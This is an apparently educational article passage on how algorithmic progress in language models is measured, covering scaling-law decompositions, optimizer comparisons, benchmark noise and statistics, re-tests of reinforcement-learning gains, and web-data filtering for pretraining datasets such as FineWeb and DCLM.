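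The size of the possible error depends on the exponent $\beta$, which describes how much extra data helps. The estimated rate of progress is divided by $\beta$, so a value that is too small makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues' fit gives a $\beta$ of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. By this rough calculation, the true rate could be about one-ninth of the estimate.

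Whitfill only suggests this, since the two exponents might differ for many other reasons. Even the direction of the bias is hard to know. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the formula understates progress. In a simulation where the true improvement in methods was 45% a year, the same statistical procedure estimated 93% when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more.

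The ninefold correction is hard to accept at face value. Applied to the whole trend, it would shrink a 22,000-fold gain over nine years to about threefold, and later experiments found a larger gain than that even in tiny models. The objection is still serious. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Whitfill proposes experiments in which the researcher, not the laboratory, decides how much compute each method gets.

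### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and have since revised their figures. They started with ablations, which replace a single component to measure how much worse the system gets. Their baseline was a modern **Transformer**, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped in one older component at a time and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a lenient target that every version could meet.

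Most of the modern components saved little. A newer activation function, the simple operation a network applies between its matrix multiplications, gave a gain of a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding token order gave 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes, made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving normalization from after each layer to before it. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them within a manageable range. Changing the optimizer also gave less than a factor of 2.

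These gains overlap, so multiplying them overestimates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting four components of the modern one at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured a gain of 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. Multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9 times.

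They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain, because the gain of 1.33 comes from trends fitted across several model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

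Gains from separate papers, each measured against its own baseline, may not multiply when combined. The speedrun avoids this problem because each record includes all the earlier changes.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

If the components save so little, the large historical gain must have another source. Gundlach and colleagues looked for it in the change from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, whereas a Transformer uses attention to access them directly.

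They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, tuned the learning rate for each kind, and fitted the power law above. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The exponent of $f(C)$ is therefore $1-0.067/0.093$, or 0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the measurements, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much at 2.5.

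The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the later components as saving the same factor at every scale. This reading is reasonable, but the small difference in exponents would still add a factor of about 1.6 over five powers of ten.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Training a Transformer with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed compute budget $C$, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ only as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Other researchers later traced much of the disagreement to the small models in Kaplan's experiments and to how his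 team counted parameters.

This change involved no new component, and its value depends heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. They found almost no gain at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, where the two rules recommend similar models, but a 3.7-fold gain at $1.3\times10^{22}$ and about an 18-fold gain at $10^{24}$. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did.

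### The decomposition

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributes a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from the ablated components and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model on each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the mixture-of-experts gain, a factor of 2, from other papers.

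Because gains multiply, their shares have to be computed from logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 352+\ln 3.7}{\ln 3360}=\frac{5.86+1.31}{8.12}\approx 0.88$$

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and the architecture alone accounts for 72%. Compared with the 22,000-fold estimate, a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) or many small untested ideas might explain it, as might an error in the exponents.

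The total gain is far lower at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all these changes together give perhaps a 20-fold gain at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. A university group training small models has therefore gained much less from a decade of research on methods than a company training large ones.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

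The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips several generations old. The largest models were smaller than the speedrun's, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers more than four orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout that range, so that finding is better supported than the 3,360-fold estimate.

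Tuning is another weak point in the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs. The Transformer's scaling exponent agrees with an independent study, but researchers have published little on scaling LSTMs because most had stopped working on them before scaling studies became common. A team that spent years tuning large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales, which a straight line fitted to tiny models would not show.

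Some of the omissions may instead make the estimated share of scale-dependent changes too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts is too low. It cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. If either study is roughly right, that share is above 88%.

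### Fast or slow, depending on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. They assume that this model is more efficient than an ordinary Transformer by a constant factor of 2. The company's efficiency then grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM with the same performance, but not at all relative to the ordinary Transformer. The growth requires no new invention, because each larger run gets more out of an advantage over the LSTM that the Transformer already had in 2017.

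A steady historical trend is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because some inventions yield larger gains at larger scales. The compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and that growth alone would make a single invention of this kind look like a regular stream of new ones. If compute stopped growing, much of the measured progress would stop too. Forethought illustrates this with an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, which ran to 2025. The total gain was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically, but 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOPs.

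A small trial can miss a major advance. A test of Chinchilla's rule at $10^{19}$ FLOPs would have shown almost no benefit. According to Ho and colleagues, LSTMs can even be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. Weight decay is a minor example, since it hurt in the speedrun but helped Muon in a much larger model.

Forethought is more hopeful about discovery. As budgets grow, a scale-dependent method becomes harder to overlook, because its advantage eventually exceeds any gain from carefully tuning the old method. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin.

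### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on old text collections reveals nothing about post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore started from benchmark scores. They combined results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related the score $S$ to training compute $F$:

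$$S=k\ln F+b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within each family differ in compute but share a training recipe. This partly answers Whitfill's objection. On average $k$ was 0.168, and among the most capable models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

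The estimate is very uncertain. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a factor of 4, while using only the LLaMA 3.1 family gives a factor of 20, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also had to assume that $k$ stays the same over time. A change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers would alter $k$, but they had too little data to test for that.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained models using published recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the newest recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the oldest, while newer datasets gave a larger gain. However, one recipe from the middle of the period did worse than GPT-2 at the largest compute budget, possibly because the benchmark scores were noisy.

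The yearly rates from all these sources differ by almost a factor of ten:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over an LSTM as compute grows, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | A best guess that includes post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
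| Patel and Han | Model recipes only, $10^{19}$ FLOPs, 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Patel and Han exclude better data, reinforcement learning and the Transformer itself, and they work at a scale where many newer components make little difference. The estimates from published models include better data, which Millidge considers the main source of the gains (*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, 2025). Anson Ho gives a reason to doubt that methods alone improve tenfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

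Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but they are hardly three measurements of one quantity. One is the 2024 estimate from text, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the falling prices of AI models.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, a fixed, modest target, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is faster than one would expect if methods had barely improved at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues credit the whole fall to better methods, though training time also depends on chip speed.

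The evidence makes it plausible that methods and data together produce a several-fold gain each year at the scale of leading models. The experiments suggest a much smaller gain from methods alone at a fixed small scale, without a change of architecture.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

At 2023 levels of compute, two large changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace. In the speedrun, most of the gain came from small changes, because it started from a Transformer and stayed at one small size, which ruled out both of the large ones.

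The large steps also look larger in hindsight because compute kept increasing after them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain over an LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute in use when it appeared in 2017, and the gain grew as compute increased. This may be why Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after 2017, even though no later architecture has replaced the Transformer as it replaced the LSTM.

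Those budgets could grow only because other researchers solved a long series of practical problems. Patel and Han argue that this was the main contribution of work on models after 2019. As models and clusters get bigger, gradients explode, memory runs out and training becomes too slow, and much of the research went into preventing these problems. Examples include better normalization and FlashAttention, which computes attention faster without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain in FLOPs is exactly 1. Little goes wrong in a 3.6-million-parameter model, so experiments at that scale show little of the value of such work. The 88% therefore describes where the savings in compute arose and does not imply that the other research was dispensable.

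Reinforcement learning on reasoning may be the next large step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more compute per answer. Forethought thinks this gain probably also depends on scale, since small models often succeed too rarely to learn from their own attempts. Nobody has yet published the curve $f(C)$ that would show whether it does.

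## Why reported gains from new methods shrink on re-test

Researchers overestimate a new method's compute-equivalent gain if they run the old method badly. This happens easily because the people who propose a method have much more reason to tune it than the method they compare it with. When others repeat the comparison with equal care for both methods, the gain usually shrinks and sometimes disappears. Chance also produces false gains, especially on small tests.

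### An undertuned baseline

AdamW, a version of Adam with a better form of weight decay, was the standard optimizer for language models for almost a decade. Researchers proposed many replacements and usually reported that these trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared ten alternatives with AdamW. They released the first version in 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

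Many earlier comparisons used the AdamW settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only its learning rate. An optimizer tested against the old settings could therefore seem to double training speed without being any better than AdamW.

Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair. Lion, an optimizer that needs less memory than AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one at a disadvantage.

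Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. Running the full search for every combination of model size and data would have taken too much compute, so on larger models they retuned only the settings whose best value shifts with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted those settings from a curve fitted to the smaller ones.

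To turn losses into speedups, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat L(D)=\alpha D^{-B}+\beta$$

If a new optimizer reaches a loss $L_{\text{new}}$ after $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens, they solve $\hat L(D_{\text{AdamW}})=L_{\text{new}}$ and report $D_{\text{AdamW}}/D_{\text{new}}$ as the speedup.

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4x speedup over AdamW. Muon and other matrix-based optimizers did best, reaching about 1.3x on models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1x and no longer showed up in benchmark scores. After the longest training, Muon averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2.

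Evidence from SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, supports the tuning explanation. Its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia, with a claimed speedup of 2, is a less obvious case. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

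### Stopping early and testing at one scale

Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the loss often drops quickly. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during this phase. A weight decay that makes the loss fall faster early on can also make it level off at a higher value later. Researchers who compare two optimizers halfway through training may therefore pick the one that would finish with the higher loss.

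The ranking of optimizers also depends on the length of the full training run. Muon was the best optimizer with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP overtook it in longer runs. Most earlier comparisons had used a single ratio of data to parameters. Developers often train on far more data than Chinchilla's rule recommends, because a small, well-trained model is cheap to run.

Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer on the smallest model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for wider models using rules derived mostly from theory. When they left the settings unchanged, the speedup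 vanished quickly as the models grew. They suspect that poorly chosen settings for large models explain most of the conflicting results.

Small tuning errors can indeed do this. If the loss falls as $L\propto C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\frac{dC}{C}=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a value that Qiu and colleagues take from earlier work, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. If the predictions were slightly worse for Muon, its advantage would look smaller than it is.

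A follow-up by Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, partly reconciles the two results. They again measured a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, the gain rose to 20–30%. Muon's advantage seems to depend on how the weights are kept from growing. Qiu and colleagues had also found that this matters as much as the learning rate.

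Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later experiments make this unlikely. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models at NVIDIA, and Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. On a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, both optimizers scored 62.2 on coding, and Muon scored 82.5 on mathematics to AdamW's 79.7. At 72 billion parameters, Muon did better on coding and worse on mathematics, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the Muon run also used a larger batch (the amount of text processed in each step) and built up to it gradually.

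### Two careful studies that disagree

At about the same time as the first study by Wen and colleagues, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models to compare eleven optimizers in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Like Wen and colleagues, they tuned each method, but they reached a different ranking. On their largest models, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS did best. Both are relatives of AdamW that don't treat the parameters as matrices. Muon came behind them, and AdamW overtook SOAP in long runs.

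Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, and AdEMAMix and MARS both work partly by averaging out noise. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' own experiments, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. Their 720-million-parameter models also used batches of a million tokens, well within the range where Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead. For those models, Wen and colleagues point instead to the learning rates, which Semenov and colleagues partly carried over from smaller models and which were well below the best values in their own searches. That is plausible, but settling it would take an experiment that changed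 only the learning rates.

The two groups agree on several practical points, such as using some weight decay and letting the learning rate fall almost to zero. Semenov and colleagues also found that they could reverse the ranking of AdamW and SOAP by changing the weight decay, the final learning rate and an extra term in the loss. A claim that one optimizer is better than another therefore needs to specify the batch size, training length and model size.

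### How much of a score is luck

Optimizer researchers at least have a steady measure, since they average the loss over a very large number of tokens. A benchmark may have only a few dozen questions. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its score on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p=0.5$, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for 30 questions and 2.2 for 500. If two models are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is $\sqrt2$ times as large. With 30 questions each, that is about 13 points, so one model would have to lead by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

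AIME'24, a standard test of reasoning, consists of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on it 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes while writing an answer. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points on AIME'24 and a similar 40-question test.

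Repeating a test removes only part of the noise. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model solves question $i$. The variance of a single run then splits in two:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\,\overline{q_i(1-q_i)}+\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$

The $q_i(1-q_i)$ term is luck in answering, which averages out over many runs. The $\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$ term is luck in which questions ended up in the test, and more runs don't reduce it. For example, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a full standard error of 8.3 points for one run, so about 6.7 points come from the choice of questions.

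A **paired comparison** removes much of this second kind of luck. Both models answer the same questions, and the researcher looks only at those where their results differ. Suppose two models each score near 50% on 500 questions and differ on 50 of them, with the new model right on 33 and the old one right on 17, so that the new model leads by 3.2 points. If the researcher treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is also 3.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, because the other 450 questions, which both models got right or both got wrong, add no noise to the difference. The same data then give fairly good evidence that the new model is better on questions of this kind.

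### What remained of the gains from reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many groups reported that further reinforcement learning had made small open models much better at mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models, all on the same software and hardware, and ran each of the small tests ten times.

Several groups had built models on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill. One had reported that its Open-RS models gained 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for R1-Distill, and these differences are well within the noise. Among the models built on R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on AIME'25, compared with 22.3% for R1-Distill on AIME'25.

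Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model, although ordinary post-training often helped as much. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement learning method, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%. On the 2025 competition, Oat-Zero had almost no effect: the model scored 8.8% with it and 8.7% without it.

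The protocol could detect large gains. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one raised its score on the 2025 competition from 7.3% to 26.0%. The weak results are therefore evidence against those particular recipes on small models, but they don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general.

### Noise that remains after careful testing

Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonBENCH* that setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, doesn't avoid seed variance. They ran various models and reasoning strategies, such as searching through several lines of thought, 30 times each on six tasks. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at higher settings. They could not identify the cause, but suggest it may come from how providers group requests together or from randomness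 within the strategies themselves.

On one of the tasks, which required combining facts from several documents to answer questions, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of runs. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have ranked them wrongly, or found a tie, almost a quarter of the time. If the gap between their scores varies roughly normally from run to run, averaging five runs of each would give the right order about 95% of the time.

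These experiments repeat the test without repeating the training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed that sets the starting values of the new parameters and the order of the data. The three copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4% on the paper's benchmark. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that the researchers had spent weeks trying to explain.

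Pairing the questions doesn't help here, because the models themselves differ. Only more training runs do. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points needs 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so the true numbers could be much lower or higher. Even 11 runs cost more than most groups can afford, which is why papers often report only one, and the temptation to report the best of several makes matters worse.

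### Earlier re-tests

Reported gains have shrunk on re-test in several areas of machine learning. In 2018 Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google compared variants of the GAN, a network trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real. They found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. In 2020 Kevin Musgrave and colleagues re-tested metric learning, in which a model learns to place similar images close together, and found that newer methods barely improved on much older ones. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single code base. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and those that helped were mostly minor or had been developed in that same code base.

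Earlier work on optimizers had also found inflated gains. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Schmidt and colleagues, who found that unequal tuning accounted for most of the claimed speedups and that the best optimizer depended on the problem. Four years later, Wen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about a new generation of optimizers. The 2021 findings had evidently done little to change how people test optimizers, probably because a weak baseline takes less work and makes a paper more impressive.

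### Whether small real gains add up

A gain that shrinks from 100% to 10% can still save money. Pretraining accounted for roughly $2.3 million of Olmo 3's cost, so a 1.1x speedup would have saved about $200,000. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both chose Muon. They pay for their own training runs, so their choice is some evidence that Muon's advantage is real at large scale.

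Small gains can also build on each other. In the speedrun's optimizer track, Wen and colleagues list 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for a tuned version of Muon. Later entries needed 3,250 and then 3,125. The first drop probably overstates Muon's advantage, since the AdamW figure comes from a single run, but the later drops together reduced the step count by a further 6% from a strong baseline.

Combining the gains reported in separate papers can overstate the total. If 20 papers each report a 5% speedup, multiplying them gives a factor of about 2.7. But some of the gains may come from weak baselines or lucky seeds, and others may overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2.7, and the only way to find out is to train a model with all 20 changes and compare it with a well-tuned model that has none.

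## How new datasets improve models

Researchers can improve a model by changing its data while keeping the training method fixed, and the gains are often larger than those from any optimizer. They can collect more data, select the more useful part, add a new kind of content, pay people for labels or worked solutions, or have another model write new text.

More text helps partly because models soon stop improving when they train on the same text repeatedly. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on the same set of only 5 billion tokens of web text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. After about three passes, the models' loss on other text rose.

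### ImageNet

ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s, combined new content with human labels. According to *Datasets*, its makers started from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a tree, with "chair" below "furniture". For each noun, they collected candidate pictures from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Searches return many wrong pictures, so the makers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to check whether each picture matched its noun, which is much easier than choosing a label from thousands. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the labelling over several years. The first release had about 5,000 categories with an average of 600 images each, and by late 2011 there were about 32,000 categories.

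A yearly competition ran from 2010 to 2017 on a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. AlexNet's victory in 2012 persuaded much of the field to adopt deep neural networks. ImageNet also became useful for problems unrelated to its categories. Researchers trained a network on it, then adapted the network to a task for which they had far fewer pictures. *Datasets* notes that practical applications that use ImageNet often use it this way.

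This history doesn't reveal how much of the progress came from the data, because networks and chips were improving at the same time.

### Changing only the dataset

Researchers isolate the effect of data by training the same model with the same method on different datasets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this experiment into a shared task. It released a pool of 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants who filter this text start with a random subset of 469 billion to 15.7 trillion tokens, depending on the scale at which they compete, and choose which documents to keep. They then train a model with a fixed recipe and test it on 53 tasks.

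The competition has five size categories. The smallest model has 412 million parameters and takes 26 chip-hours to train, while the largest run takes 7,300. At two dollars per chip-hour, these cost about $50 and $15,000. The cheap run is only useful if it predicts the results of the expensive one, so Li and colleagues tested ten ways of selecting data at several sizes. Scores on a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on the smallest model and 0.98 with scores on a 3-billion-parameter model. Rankings of datasets therefore seem to change less with model size than rankings of optimizers do, at least over this range.

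Li and colleagues then compared ways of judging a document's quality. Keeping the pages with the most important incoming links made the model worse. Asking a language model whether a page was helpful made it somewhat better. The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages.

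The model's performance depended heavily on where the good examples came from. Its average score on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, was 35.7 with examples from Wikipedia and 41.0 with examples from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People's judgements of quality were of little use for finding good training text.

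The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps the top 10% of documents by this classifier's score. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of its tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The same model trained on the same amount of text from FineWeb-Edu, a rival dataset, scored 37.3%. Li and colleagues also trained a model for longer and nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B with less than a sixth of the compute. That result is weaker evidence about data selection, because they also added code and mathematics to the training data and averaged two final versions of the model. Llama differs in other ways as well.

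### From web pages to training text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented every step of their filtering. At each step, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the text with and without the change. They trained two models per version, with different random samples and seeds, and compared the average results.

Penedo and colleagues began with 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these contain many menus and other repeated page elements, so the researchers extracted the text from the original pages instead. Training on this text produced a better model. They then removed adult sites, pages not in English and highly repetitive pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

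The next step was to remove near-duplicates. Their program reduces the five-word sequences in each document to 112 numbers, so that two documents agree on any one number with a probability equal to their similarity $s$, the share of sequences they have in common. It divides the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on a whole group. The probability of this is

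$$P(s)=1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

Documents with a similarity of 0.9 almost always match, while those at 0.75 match 77% of the time and those at 0.5 match 5% of the time.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, starting with the newest. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the model barely improved. To find out why, they trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text removed from it. The removed text produced the better model. The text that was kept included more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years, so the procedure had found newer copies of them and deleted the old ones. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model.

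Penedo and colleagues then added rules for filtering individual pages. They borrowed most of them from C4, an older dataset, but left out C4's most effective rule, which deletes lines without final punctuation, because it would have removed about 30% of the text. To design their own rules, they computed more than 50 statistics on the better and worse versions of the 2013 snapshot and looked for those that differed most. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained models to test these and kept three, one of which removes pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens.

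FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a dataset of web pages, selected for educational value. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small model trained to imitate those ratings then rated all of FineWeb. The subset contains the pages that scored at least 3, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on it instead of FineWeb raised a model's score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

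"Better data" here means data that improves scores on these tests. The classifier favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predict Wikipedia and academic text better than models trained on FineWeb, but they predict most ordinary web text and social media worse. Strict selection also leaves less text to train on. A developer who wanted 20 trillion tokens, the amount NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, would have to train on all of FineWeb-Edu about 15 times.

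### Later comparisons

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han varied both the dataset and the model recipe. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, replacing a 2019 dataset with one from 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for the newer model recipe. The two gains were mostly independent. Across a grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, the sum of a fixed recipe effect and a fixed dataset effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

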